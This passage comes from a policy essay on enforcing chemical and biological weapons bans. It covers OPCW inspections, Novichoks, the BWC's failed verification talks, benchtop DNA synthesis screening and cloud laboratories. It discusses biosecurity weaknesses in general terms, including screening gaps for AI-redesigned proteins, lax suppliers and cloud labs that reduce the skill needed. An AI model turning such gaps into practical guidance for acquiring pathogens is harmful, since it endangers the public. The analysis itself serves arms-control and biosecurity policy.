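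The last row of the table covers what the treaty calls "other chemical production facilities", which are ordinary plants that make organic (carbon-based) chemicals not listed on any schedule. Unusually, they come under the treaty because of what their equipment could do. A plant built to make pesticides already has reactors, corrosion-resistant pipework and trained staff, and some pesticides are chemically close to nerve agents. The threshold is lower, at 30 tonnes, for compounds containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine because many of the classic agents contain those elements.

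The conversion of old weapons factories shows how alike weapons plants and civilian plants can be. Fourteen states have declared 97 factories that once made chemical weapons or filled munitions with them. The OPCW reported that by August 2025 states had destroyed 74 of these and converted the other 23 to peaceful work. The agency still inspects some of the former factories because a conversion might be reversible.

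More than 4,000 ordinary plants fall under these rules, far more than the sites that handle scheduled chemicals. States must update the list every year, but they need not name the chemicals, and they report only broad ranges of output. Inspectors give several days' notice and normally have 24 hours on site. They mainly check that the plant does what the state declared and, in particular, that it makes no Schedule 1 chemical. Companies can protect trade secrets by negotiating which areas and documents the inspectors see.

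Between 1997 and August 2025 the OPCW carried out 4,891 industry inspections in more than 80 countries, or about 170 a year. In the years just before the Covid-19 pandemic it carried out 241 a year, 169 of them at ordinary plants. With 4,000 such plants, the average site could expect a visit about once every 24 years. If the OPCW chose plants at random, each would have about a 35 per cent chance of at least one visit in a decade. It actually considers factors such as plant type and location, so some sites have a higher chance.

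The monitoring places only a light burden on each plant. According to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*, officials contact about 350 organisations a year for information on their chemical work. The law applies to universities and individuals as well as companies, and anyone who wants to make, keep or use certain very toxic chemicals needs a licence. For nearly everyone else, complying means filling in forms. Plants can go on making what they made before, so the prohibition has stayed narrow even though the monitoring covers a large part of an industry.

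This goes against step 5 of the argument, which holds that an enforcer must restrict general-purpose equipment itself. The chemical treaty has left such equipment in private hands for almost thirty years. But the burden is light partly because plants are rarely checked. Visiting every ordinary plant once a year would take about 24 times as many of these inspections, and each visit would show only what the plant was doing that day.

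Compliance with the declaration requirement is also uneven. The OPCW reported that only 72 states had filed their declarations for 2025 by the deadline of 31 March 2026. A year earlier 76 had filed on time, and the total for that round had reached 101 by March 2026. The missing declarations are less worrying because many of the treaty's 193 members have little or no chemical industry. Still, inspectors rely on declarations, so they start each year with incomplete information.

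### What the list missed

The Novichok nerve agents show why the treaty needs the general purpose criterion as well as the schedules. Soviet chemists developed them in secret from the 1970s, and their structures fell outside the families of nerve agents in Schedule 1. Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist who had worked in the programme, revealed its existence in the early 1990s and published formulas in a book in 2008. Member states still didn't add them to Schedule 1. Some governments appear to have thought that listing them would draw attention to them, a drawback of any public list of dangerous things.

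In March 2018 someone put a Novichok nerve agent on the front door handle of Sergei Skripal's house in Salisbury, England. Skripal, a former Russian military intelligence officer who had spied for Britain, was poisoned along with his daughter, and both survived. Dawn Sturgess, who lived nearby, died that July after spraying herself from a discarded perfume bottle that contained the poison. Britain blamed the Russian state, which denied involvement.

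The poison was already a chemical weapon under Article II, because smearing it on a door is not a permitted purpose. So Britain did not have to argue that an unlisted substance should count, and the OPCW could send experts to confirm what it was. In November 2019 the member states added several families of these agents to Schedule 1, the first addition to the schedules since the treaty came into force. The change took effect in June 2020.

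For all those years the ban covered Novichoks, but routine monitoring did not. States did not have to declare that they made them, and inspectors at ordinary plants looked mainly for Schedule 1 chemicals, which did not include Novichoks. A ban based on purpose can be complete even while inspectors depend on a list that may be decades out of date. An enforcer that adopted the criterion would therefore need people to revise the list as the chemistry changes.

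### Governments that cheat and groups too small to see

Syria joined the treaty in 2013 after a sarin attack near Damascus, and international teams then removed and destroyed more than 1,300 tons of declared chemicals. The OPCW could never confirm that Syria's declaration was complete. It documented numerous uses of chemical weapons after Syria joined and identified the Syrian armed forces as responsible for some of them. Its inspectors have worked in the country continuously since soon after Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, looking for what that government hid.

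A treaty member that suspects another of cheating can demand a challenge inspection, at short notice and anywhere in that state's territory. The accused state cannot refuse, and only a three-quarters majority of the OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection. No state has asked for one in the treaty's 28 years. An inspection that found nothing would embarrass the accuser and might provoke a demand in return, so governments seem to prefer other routes, such as the technical help Britain requested after the Salisbury poisoning. An independent enforcer could order these inspections without waiting for a government to ask. That is an argument for giving it the power, but it would then decide for itself when to enter a country's most secret sites.

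Small groups are a separate problem, because the monitoring thresholds are set for the quantities armies need. In March 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. It had bought its ingredients through companies it controlled, and the treaty was not yet in force. Present rules might catch purchases on that scale, but they would be unlikely to catch a laboratory making a few litres, because international inspectors don't visit a site that small unless its government declares it. Detecting such laboratories depends on national police and licensing.

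Chemical weapons are poorly suited to causing a global catastrophe, however, because killing on that scale would take enormous quantities. An enforcer concerned only with Bostrom's threshold, the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, might reasonably leave chemical weapons to the OPCW, but it would have to cover germs because they multiply.

### The biological treaty has the rule without the inspectors

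Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention bars members from ever developing, producing, stockpiling or otherwise acquiring germs or toxins of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". The article also bans weapons and equipment designed to deliver them in war. This is the general purpose criterion again, and its breadth is useful in a field that changes quickly. Richard Guthrie, who reports on the treaty's meetings in Geneva, points out in a background note in CBW Events' *The BWC Working Group* (2026) that the criterion covers pathogens and toxins no one has yet discovered.

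The treaty has no inspectors and no agency like the OPCW. A secretariat of about four people in Geneva supports meetings and collects annual reports on topics such as biodefence programmes and unusual disease outbreaks. Many members never send a report, and nobody has the authority to check those that arrive. A state that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where five permanent members hold a veto. Russia used this procedure in 2022 over American-funded laboratories in Ukraine, and only China voted with it for an investigation.

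The Soviet Union showed how little such a ban could constrain a determined state. It was one of the three governments that hold the treaty's official texts, yet it expanded its biological weapons programme soon after signing. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise and employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty residents. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and this remained the official account until Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the military cause in 1992.

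Under a treaty like the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Soviet Union would have had to declare Biopreparat's factories as ordinary plants and open them to inspectors. Soviet officials might still have deceived the inspectors, as Syrian officials later did, but they would have had to keep up the deception at dozens of sites for years. Because there were no inspections, they only had to deny that they had a weapons program.

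In CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), Guthrie observes that biological weapons have not become as widespread over the past half-century as many commentators feared, and he gives the treaty a major part of the credit. Another explanation could be that armies find germs slow, unpredictable and likely to infect their own side. That would reassure an enforcer about governments, but not much about Bostrom's apocalyptic residual, who might be attracted to an uncontrollable disease.

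### Why the inspection talks failed

The Soviet revelations and the discovery of Iraq's biological weapons programme persuaded many governments that the treaty needed a way to check compliance. In 1995 a group open to all members began negotiating a protocol, a legally binding addition to the treaty. The group's Hungarian chairman, Tibor Tóth, proposed a draft of about 200 pages in 2001. It would have required states to declare their biodefence programmes and certain other facilities. An international body would have visited some of those sites at random and investigated suspected violations.

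In July 2001 the American ambassador, Donald Mahley, told the negotiators that the United States could not support the draft, even with further changes to the text. His main objections were that the measures would not reliably catch cheats, since biological equipment has so many legitimate uses; that they would expose American biodefence work to countries that might exploit its weak points; and that visits would put companies' confidential information at risk. The other delegations decided that a protocol without the United States was not worth completing. That December, at a conference to review the treaty, the United States proposed ending the negotiating group's mandate, and the meeting broke up without a final declaration.

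The first reason is the most important for an enforcer, because if it is right, political will would not help. Quantity is much weaker evidence in biology than in chemistry. An army that intends to use nerve gas needs tonnes of it, which would be hard to explain. Bacteria can grow from a tiny sample into a large batch within days, in the kind of fermenter that makes vaccines or detergent enzymes. A state therefore has no need to keep a stockpile that inspectors could find, and a clean inspection might give false reassurance.

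An American experiment supported this view. In a project called Bacchus, around 1999 and 2000, a Pentagon agency had a small team build a germ factory in the Nevada desert with equipment bought on the open market. The team made harmless relatives of the anthrax bacterium, and its purchases attracted no official attention. They would have been hard to catch with a list of suspicious equipment, because each item was ordinary.

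Iraq provides evidence on the other side. After the 1991 Gulf War, a UN commission had the right to inspect almost anything in the country, and for years Iraq denied having made biological weapons. The inspectors found that it had imported about 39 tonnes of growth medium, which is used to grow bacteria, while its hospitals needed only a small fraction of a tonne each year. In July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced germs for weapons at a plant it had presented as an animal feed factory. So inspectors can detect a biological programme from the quantities involved if they can trace supplies through a whole economy. But Iraq had lost a war and was under sanctions. No state has accepted such inspection powers voluntarily, and the 2001 draft would have given inspectors far weaker ones.

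Other explanations of the refusal place more weight on commercial interests. The American drug industry objected strongly to random visits, because a company's most valuable property may be a strain of microbe, which an inspector could carry away on a swab. The chemical industry, by contrast, had helped to work out its own inspection rules in the years before the chemical weapons treaty.

Secrecy about biodefence may have mattered even more. In September 2001 the *New York Times* reported on Bacchus and other classified projects, one of which had built a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet to study it. Officials considered this permitted protective work, but critics thought it came close to breaching Article I. The United States had not reported such projects under the treaty and did not want to discuss them with visitors. The general purpose criterion makes this problem unavoidable, because protecting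 people from a weapon sometimes requires making a small amount of it, and a rival may not believe the explanation.

The dispute over trade was older and involved more countries. Iran and some developing states wanted the protocol to curb Western export controls on biological equipment, which they considered discriminatory. The United States and its allies feared that a protocol would weaken those controls. Several governments probably also had doubts about inspections but did not have to voice them after the American refusal.

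These explanations are compatible, but they suggest different remedies. If the trouble was secrecy, better rules on access might solve it, as the chemical treaty's negotiated access partly does. If the trouble was that inspectors can't tell a vaccine plant from a weapons plant, an enforcer would have to monitor much more than declared sites, including suppliers, orders and staff.

### Negotiations in 2026

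Verification stayed off the agenda until 2022, when the treaty's Ninth Review Conference set up a working group on strengthening the convention. The group covers seven topics, including compliance, scientific developments and international assistance. It decides by consensus, so one objection can block the whole package. In CBW Events, Guthrie reported clear agreement in February 2026 that the next review conference, due in 2027, should create another group to discuss compliance and verification. Delegates disagreed about its scope. Some insisted that only legally binding measures could work, others wanted to explore voluntary measures as well, and the United States proposed limiting verification to the treaty's first two articles, which forbid members to make or keep biological weapons and require them to get rid of any they have.

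After the latest session, in August, the treaty's secretariat calculated that delegates had accepted 93.5 per cent of the draft report, formally or informally. This somewhat overstates the progress, because the acceptance is provisional until they agree on the whole document. According to CBW Events, the main disputes still open include the role of consensus in the new bodies, the powers of the annual meeting of members and the old quarrel over export restrictions. Iran and Russia had raised most of the objections in recent sessions, and the United States questioned references to legally binding measures. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who had presided over the 2022 conference, told the closing meeting that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding", according to a United Nations transcript.

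Delegates have one more week, from 7 to 11 December 2026. Malcolm Dando and Simon Whitby, specialists in biological disarmament, wrote in CBW Magazine (2025) that strengthening the treaty soon looked unlikely. They argued that when an opportunity comes, an effective treaty will need declarations, visits and inspections like those in the chemical weapons treaty. Success in December would only allow the 2027 conference to set up the verification group, whose members would then start discussing what inspectors might check, 26 years after the United States rejected the protocol.

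## Benchtop DNA synthesis

DNA synthesis gives an enforcer more information than it gets from the fermenters in the dispute over biological inspections. Anyone who wants DNA made has to specify its exact sequence, so the maker can check the request against a list of dangerous sequences before starting work. Controls can therefore target a short list of products even though the equipment is general-purpose.

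Companies have done this checking because they make nearly all the synthetic DNA that laboratories use. Benchtop machines could let laboratories print their own DNA instead of ordering it. The same list could still be used, but someone would have to apply it in every laboratory that owned a machine.

### From ordering DNA to printing it

DNA is a chain made from four kinds of chemical units, called bases and abbreviated A, C, G and T. In most organisms two matching chains pair up, so biologists measure the length of double-stranded DNA in base pairs. The order of the bases carries instructions, many of them for building proteins. Synthesis means making a chain in a chosen order, without copying it from a living thing.

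Researchers usually order DNA by entering the sequence they want on a supplier's website, and the company makes the DNA and posts it. Carter, Yassif and Isaac (2023) interviewed more than 30 experts for *Benchtop DNA Synthesis Devices*, a report for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American security non-profit. They name IDT, Twist and Thermo Fisher among the leading suppliers, and say the industry sped up the development of Covid-19 tests and vaccines.

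The length of a piece of DNA largely determines what a laboratory can do with it. Nearly every molecular biology laboratory uses single chains of up to about 60 bases, for instance in tests that detect a virus in a swab. Double-stranded pieces of 500 to 5,000 base pairs can carry one or more genes. A genome, an organism's complete set of genetic instructions, is longer still. Most viral genomes have 10,000 to 200,000 base pairs, and bacterial genomes typically have millions.

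Benchtop machines have existed since the 1980s, but they make only short chains of DNA. The older ones use toxic chemicals and need trained technicians. Newer ones work in water and use enzymes, the proteins that drive chemical reactions in cells. The French company DNA Script, which launched the first enzymatic printer in 2021, claims that a user can set it up in 15 minutes, and expects such machines to become "as ubiquitous as sequencers and microscopes". A laboratory with a printer doesn't have to wait for deliveries or show its designs to a supplier. Drug companies like that privacy, but it worries biosecurity specialists.

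### The forecasts and the machines on sale

Carter and colleagues reported in May 2023 that benchtop machines could reliably print up to 200 bases. *Securing Benchtop DNA Synthesizers* (2024), from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, gives a limit of 120. The difference comes mainly from which machines each study counted, since older chemical printers can reach about 200 bases and IFP concentrated on the newer kind.

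Both studies forecast that benchtop devices will make much longer DNA. IFP's ranges cover the middle half of estimates from professional forecasters on the prediction platform Metaculus. The dates for Carter and colleagues count their "2–5 years" and "5–10 years" from 2023.

| Forecast | Made in | Machine that makes 5,000 base pairs or more | Machine that makes 10,000 base pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
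| Carter and colleagues | May 2023 | 2025 to 2028, "very likely" (5,000 to 7,000) | Possible between 2028 and 2033 |
| IFP | December 2024 | September 2028 (August 2027 to May 2030) | July 2030 (July 2028 to January 2033) |

Neither milestone had arrived by April 2026, judging by an inventory in *Reagent Supply-Chain Structure for Benchtop DNA Synthesizers* (Rossa, 2026), which was compiled at a hackathon, partly with AI tools. DNA Script's printer made single chains of 120 bases, or 165 with a special kit, about a thirtieth of the first milestone. Two other companies, Evonetix and Switchback Systems, advertised machines that would make gene-length DNA, but Evonetix was still taking advance orders and Switchback was still developing its machine. The inventory did not cover Asian manufacturers systematically, so a Chinese machine could be further along.

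One machine on sale, the BioXp from the American company Telesis Bio, can produce long DNA, up to about 7,000 base pairs. It does this by joining short chains that the customer orders from Telesis, which checks the sequence when it receives the order. So the most capable machine on the market still depended on a supplier that could refuse an order. In 2023 Telesis planned to add DNA printing to the BioXp, starting that year, but Rossa's inventory three years later still describes it as an assembler.

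Cost may have slowed progress as much as chemistry has. IFP put the price of DNA Script's printer at $292,000 and the larger BioXp at $418,700. Mail-order companies sell DNA close to cost and sometimes below it, and they can adopt the same enzymes and robots. One forecaster doubted that many laboratories would pay for a machine that made 5,000 to 10,000 base pairs, because most can already buy shorter pieces cheaply and join them. The group's middle estimate was that manufacturers would have sold 54 machines able to make 5,000 base pairs worldwide by 2030. If that is right, an enforcer would have fewer of these machines to monitor than the IAEA has nuclear sites, but it would have to monitor most of biology if DNA Script is right that printers will become as common as microscopes.

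How much the machines would add to the danger depends on what else a malicious user lacks. Most of the experts whom Carter and colleagues consulted thought that easier access to DNA would lower some of the barriers to making a pathogen. A few thought that anyone with the hands-on skill for the remaining work would not find DNA much of an obstacle. If they are right, the steps in the earlier five-step example are not independent, and a machine would add almost nothing for groups with that skill. It would add more if laboratory robots or AI advice made the skilled work easier for everyone else.

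DNA synthesis is not a bottleneck like enriched uranium, because dangerous microbes also exist in nature and in laboratory collections, where someone could collect or steal them without ordering from a company that screens orders. Screening matters most for pathogens that no longer circulate or that nobody has yet created, and an enforcer worried about a future engineered plague would care a lot about those.

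### Checking the order against a list

*Sequence screening* means checking ordered DNA against a database of dangerous sequences before making it. The companies that make the DNA do this themselves. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an association of suppliers in Asia, Europe and North America, sets voluntary standards in line with guidance that the US government first issued in 2010. Under that guidance, companies checked whether orders for double-stranded DNA longer than 200 bases matched a pathogen or toxin on the government's lists, and whether customers were who they claimed to be. In 2023 Carter and colleagues knew of no government that required any of this by law.

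When an order matches the list, the company asks the customer what the DNA is for, and a virologist with a good answer will normally receive the DNA. Like the schedules in the chemical weapons treaty, the list identifies the cases in which someone should ask about purpose. This restriction leaves nearly all of biology alone, but the company has to check every order to enforce it.

Questioning customers is also a burden. Suppose, with invented numbers, that suppliers fill a million orders a year, that ten come from people who intend harm, and that the software flags nine of those ten along with one in a hundred of the rest. Staff would have to question about 10,000 honest customers to question nine dangerous ones. Screening shorter pieces makes this worse, because a short stretch of a dangerous genome is more likely to resemble part of a harmless relative's genome. Many of the false alarms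 would involve people who study infectious diseases or develop vaccines, since their orders most resemble the sequences on the list.

Screening also misses some dangerous sequences. In 2025 a Microsoft-led team reported that screening software had missed some dangerous proteins redesigned by AI tools, until its developers patched it. *Fragment regulation closes a loophole in DNA synthesis screening* (Edison, Toner and Esvelt, 2026) describes a purchasing test in which most of the suppliers approached filled orders that screening should have stopped.

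The AI result shows a limit of screening against any list of sequences. Screening has mostly worked by resemblance, so it detects a dangerous sequence when it is similar to a known one. Blocking listed sequences, like leaving viruses out of Evo 2's training data, does not remove the general ability to design biology, which can produce a protein with a familiar function but an unfamiliar sequence. The patch shows that developers can improve the software, but someone has to find each gap first, and in this case defenders found it.

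The purchasing test is less discouraging in one respect, because it measured how well companies apply an existing list, which better rules and unannounced tests could improve without new science.

Secrecy makes the list of dangerous sequences harder to maintain, much as it seems to have made the Novichoks harder to list. Governments hesitate to publish exactly which sequences worry them, so each company has to decide unclear cases for itself. Carter and colleagues found that suppliers already struggled to do so.

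### Five places to put the control

When a laboratory orders DNA from a company, the company knows both who the customer is and what sequence they want. The manufacturer of a benchtop synthesizer knows who the buyer is at the time of sale but may never learn what the machine makes. Enforcers could intervene at several points, some of which would affect far more ordinary laboratories than others.

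Customer checks affect the most people, because practically every molecular biology laboratory buys synthetic DNA. A university or drug company has to do little more than prove its identity when it opens an account. People without an institution, such as founders of very small firms and amateurs in community laboratories, have a harder time. Carter and colleagues discuss licences that a government or independent body could issue to legitimate users, but found no agreement on who counts as one and no organisation offering such a service. They also identify a deeper problem, that a person skilled enough to be dangerous may look exactly like a legitimate researcher and may work in a legitimate laboratory. Bostrom's staff background checks address that case better than a check at the point of sale.

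Printers can also be resold, so a manufacturer that knows its first customer well may know nothing about whoever buys the machine second-hand five years later. Carter and colleagues recommend that manufacturers screen each new owner before the machine will run, and verify users periodically after that.

Checking sequences is harder on a printer than at a company. The printer can send each request to the manufacturer or a central server for approval, or check it against a list stored locally. Customers who bought a printer for privacy prefer the local check, but IFP argues strongly for the central one. An offline printer can refuse a request, but nobody learns that a user has tried ten times, and the printer's list goes out of date. Interviewees also told Carter and colleagues that users might tamper with a local check, and that some might be students who were simply tired of delays.

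Privacy and central checking may be compatible. SecureDNA, a non-profit screening service, encrypts requests so that its operators can't read them. For laboratories that keep machines off the internet, a central server can approve a request and issue a digital permission that staff carry in on a small hardware key. According to IFP, SecureDNA has already built this for benchtop machines. The system resembles Nielsen's hope for surveillance with mathematical guarantees, but it covers only one kind of machine, and it guarantees who can read a request, not how well dangerous requests are recognised.

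Every printing job would then be checked, so everyone who owned a connected printer would be monitored. An honest laboratory would notice this only when a job matched the list.

The third point is the machine. IFP proposes requiring a security certificate before a benchtop synthesiser can be sold, much as American law requires most medical devices to go through a regulator first. This would burden a handful of manufacturers directly and their customers only through the price. The rule's effect depends heavily on which machines the regulator covers. Carter and colleagues recommend covering those that can automatically make accurate double-stranded DNA of 200 base pairs or more. Few such machines exist, and IFP's forecasters expected 17 to 297 machines able to make 1,000 base pairs to be sold by 2030 (again the middle half of their estimates). A rule that covered every machine able to make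 50 bases would also include the chemical printers that laboratories have been buying since the 1990s.

Some of the experts whom Carter and colleagues interviewed thought the new enzymatic DNA printers were safer than the older chemical ones. Once a chemical printer is in place, its maker may have little contact with the owner and cannot see what the owner prints. Enzymatic printers are more likely to stay connected to their makers for technical reasons, which gives the makers a chance to check each job.

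But the synthesiser may be disappearing as a separate machine. Rossa lists several products that consist only of chemicals and instructions, for use with the general-purpose robots and heating blocks that many laboratories already own. A regulator who licenses synthesisers has nothing to license here. Licensing laboratory robots too would extend a rule about a few hundred machines to ordinary laboratory equipment, as one would expect from the fourth step of the argument against the narrow enforcer.

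The remaining option is to control the reagents, the chemicals and enzymes that a synthesiser consumes. Rossa found that every synthesiser on or near the market that makes long DNA without much skill from the user needs supplies from its own manufacturer. A manufacturer could stop supplying customers who failed a check, which would affect all the laboratories that own those machines and no others. IFP would go further and record every transfer of the reagents, as American law requires for prescription drugs. Controlling supplies also works for chemical kits, since the company that sells them can ask who is buying. It works badly for older synthesisers, because many suppliers sell the chemicals they need, and tracking those would involve many laboratories whose machines make only short chains.

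Bostrom's proposed service, run by a few closely monitored firms, would avoid most of this because the printers would not spread. He also advises researchers and funders to "think twice" before speeding up the development of these printers, because he thinks they could directly help someone make a biological weapon. This follows from his principle of differential technological development, which is to slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones so that the protection arrives first.

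His proposed ban on long-DNA printers would take away almost nothing in 2026, because nearly every laboratory already gets its DNA from a company. In ten years it might mean confiscating equipment from thousands of hospitals and universities. A ban may not be necessary, since few people would want a printer if governments subsidised the central suppliers or sold DNA very cheaply to legitimate researchers. A couple of the experts consulted by Carter and colleagues, who also wanted to keep the new machines off the market, suggested these measures.

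The drawbacks of relying on a few central providers include slower research and less privacy. Those providers would see the unpublished designs of every competitor in the drug industry, unless they used encryption like SecureDNA's, and laboratories far from a provider would still have to wait for deliveries. The safety of a central service also depends on its screening, and the purchasing test suggests that even central suppliers did not screen well. The monitoring Bostrom calls for would therefore have to include checks on their screening. Most of Carter and colleagues' interviewees preferred to let benchtop machines be sold and extend the existing checks to them, and thought this could reduce the risk without unduly limiting research.

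### The law in late 2026

Export controls are the oldest binding rules on synthesisers. The Australia Group, whose members coordinate their export licences to slow the spread of chemical and biological weapons, lists automated machines designed to make continuous DNA longer than 1,500 bases with an error rate below 5 per cent. The United States uses the same threshold, and since 2021 it has also controlled some software for designing the assembly of long DNA. The BioXp meets the definition. A company may need a licence to export one, but the controls don't apply to domestic sales.

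Enforcement has been patchy. IFP points out that the Australia Group cannot compel its members, and quotes a disclosure by the BioXp's manufacturer that distributors had sold some of its products indirectly into embargoed countries. Several experts told Carter and colleagues that the software rule would be hard to enforce because developers can share code openly.

In the United States, the rules began as voluntary guidance, issued in 2010. The government updated it in October 2023 and extended it to benchtop machines. In April 2024 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued a Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, which it revised that September. (Nucleic acids are DNA and RNA.) The framework would require recipients of federal research money to buy from suppliers and manufacturers that screened, so a company with no federally funded customers could ignore it.

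In May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order on the safety of biological research that put the framework on hold while the office revised it. According to *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, the order required the office to add ways of enforcing the framework and to develop a strategy for laboratories without federal funding.

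The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), S.3741, would replace the voluntary system with legal requirements. Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the bill in January 2026. It would give the Secretary of Commerce a year to write rules for anyone who sells synthetic DNA or synthesis machines to people in the United States, including resellers. Sellers would have to verify their customers and screen for every sequence on an official list. A seller that broke the rules could owe up to $750,000 in damages, and an individual up to $500,000.

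Several provisions address the weaknesses of a list. The secretary could provisionally add a newly discovered danger before a full review, and would have to revisit the rules at least every two years. Auditors would test sellers at random intervals, much as Edison, Toner and Esvelt did. Government scientists would work on models that predict what a sequence does, which might catch a redesigned protein that resembles nothing on the list.

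The bill would impose few duties on ordinary laboratories. Established universities could qualify for faster review, and clearly harmless products would be exempt from customer checks. Recipients of federal money would have to buy from sellers that comply. Twist, IDT and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks all support the bill, according to Senator Tom Cotton's office, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2026) noted that many leading American firms already meet the standards it would set. That partly explains the three companies' support, since the law would also apply to competitors that save money by not screening. In June 2026 the bill was still with the Senate's commerce committee, according to Policy Soup's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*.

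California acted first, with a law reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1864* (2026). The governor signed it on 30 September 2026, and it should take effect at the start of 2027. It forbids companies to make or sell synthesis machines or covered DNA in the state unless they follow the federal framework of September 2024 and publish a statement that they do. The law treats every "should" in the framework as a requirement. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $5,000 a day, or about $1.8 million for a year of violations.

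The law explicitly exempts customers, as well as activities such as drug research, clinical testing and gene therapy. It would affect a California laboratory with a DNA printer only through whatever checks the manufacturer built in. The law provides for no inspectors or test purchases, so evidence of compliance comes mainly from the companies' own statements. It also adopts the framework in its 2024 form, so if the federal government improves it, California's companies need not follow the new version until the legislature changes the law. The parts of the 2024 version that were due to start in October 2026 won't apply in the state until October 2027.

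Other governments are at earlier stages. In New York, a bill covering DNA suppliers and machine manufacturers passed the state Assembly in March 2026 and went to the Senate's health committee, according to PolicyRisk's *Relates to the operation of gene synthesis providers*. Britain published voluntary screening guidance in October 2024. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would place legal duties on sellers of synthetic DNA and synthesis equipment across the European Union. The proposal needs approval from the European Parliament and the member states.

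All of these rules apply to sellers and not to the buyer's own research, so lawmakers have so far regulated a very general technology without restricting much of the science that uses it. But Carter and colleagues warned that strict rules in one country could push less scrupulous manufacturers, or their customers, to places with weaker ones, and they thought international standards might work better. The Nuclear Threat Initiative has helped to set up the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science to promote such standards, but that body cannot make companies or governments adopt them.

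## Automated and remotely operated laboratories

Most of the work of making something from synthetic DNA remains after the DNA arrives. A few of Carter and colleagues' experts think DNA is no great obstacle to people who can do that work. If they are right, the limiting factor is skill, and laboratories where robots do the handling could let untrained people do the work.

### Experiments by remote control

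OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers protein synthesis cost* defines a cloud laboratory as "an automated wet lab run remotely through software". A wet lab works with liquids, cells and chemicals. *Cloud Labs and Other New Actors in the Biotechnology Ecosystem* (Brockmann, Héau and Maletta, 2025) describes how a customer uses a cloud laboratory. The customer opens an account with a name, an affiliation and a means of payment, then plans the experiment in the provider's software, which turns the plan into code for the machines. The customer then sends samples to the laboratory or uses the provider's stock. Robots run the experiment while the customer watches the data arrive and perhaps adjusts the settings. The customer then downloads the results, and sometimes the provider ships back whatever the robots made.

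Carnegie Mellon University based the first large university laboratory of this kind on the platform of Emerald, a private company, according to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026). Emerald Cloud Lab's *Traditional Labs Present Barriers to Experimentation* advertises more than 150 instruments and an on-site team of scientists to deal with faults. In March 2026, Ginkgo Bioworks (2026) opened its Boston laboratory, which has over 70 instruments, to customers through a web browser. Customers can describe a procedure in ordinary language, and a software agent gives a price and assesses whether the machines can do it.

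An autonomous or "self-driving" laboratory adds software that reads the results and chooses the next experiment. Brockmann and colleagues note that the boundary between these and other automated laboratories is not settled. The idea is older than language models. *Automated Biomedical Research Laboratories* traces it to Adam, a "robot scientist" that its designers first described in 2004. Adam formed hypotheses about yeast genes and tested them with its own equipment, and people later confirmed its conclusions by hand.

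### GPT-5 and 36,000 recipes

The largest recent demonstration connected GPT-5, an OpenAI language model, to Ginkgo's laboratory to lower the cost of cell-free protein synthesis, which uses cells' protein-making machinery without keeping the cells alive. The mixture contains many ingredients whose proportions affect both yield and cost, so there are far more possible recipes than anyone could try.

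Ginkgo Bioworks (2026) explains how the loop worked. GPT-5 had internet access, data-analysis software and a preprint describing the best published method. It proposed a batch of recipes, a separate program rejected any that the machines could not sensibly run, and the robots mixed and measured the rest. GPT-5 then used the data to design the next batch. The system tested 36,000 recipes in six rounds over six months. The cost of the test protein, which glows green, fell about 40 per cent, from $698 to $422 a gram. The abstract of the preprint on this work, *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, also reports 27 per cent more protein per litre.

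These are the companies' own figures, and the preprint had not been peer reviewed when Yellowstone Public Radio's *Scientists are teaching AI-powered robots to run lab experiments* (2026) covered it in June. Ginkgo sells the carts and the cloud laboratory used in the experiment, as Buntz (2026) points out in *Ginkgo co-founder Reshma Shetty on autonomous labs, AI-designed experiments*. GPT-5 also started from a good method, which seems to come from *Design-driven optimization of low-cost reagent formulations*, where a human team tested 1,231 recipes and cut the cost of earlier reagent mixtures by 95 per cent on average. GPT-5 tried about 29 times as many recipes for a smaller gain, though a second improvement is usually harder to find than the first.

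People prepared the reagents, loaded and unloaded the machines, and monitored the process. Ginkgo's founders told a radio reporter that humans still have to supply the right questions and constraints. *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) likewise warns against giving the AI all the credit.

The task suited the method unusually well because an instrument can measure the brightness of a glowing protein in hundreds of tiny samples at once, which gives the software a number to improve, and a failed recipe costs almost nothing. Much of biology has no comparable measure for software to improve.

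### The skill that weapons programmes lacked

Someone who wants to cause harm might use a cloud laboratory to avoid years of training. Brockmann and colleagues think a small group could get by with fewer qualified people, shorten its testing and leave less evidence, since it would own no equipment. A government could hide its requests behind a respectable university. Brockmann and colleagues add that a cloud laboratory would help only with development and testing. Producing a weapon in quantity and getting it to work outside the laboratory would remain serious hurdles, and they consider it highly unlikely that anyone could make military amounts in one undetected.

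Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biodefence at George Mason University, has a more basic objection. She argues that weapons programmes have mostly failed or stalled for lack of *tacit knowledge*, the skill people acquire through practice and cannot fully write down. *What are the Barriers to Bioweapons* (Adalja, 2015) credits the scholar Kathleen Vogel with identifying its role. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley interviewed former American and Soviet weapons scientists for her book *Barriers to bioweapons*, and her best-known case is Soviet.

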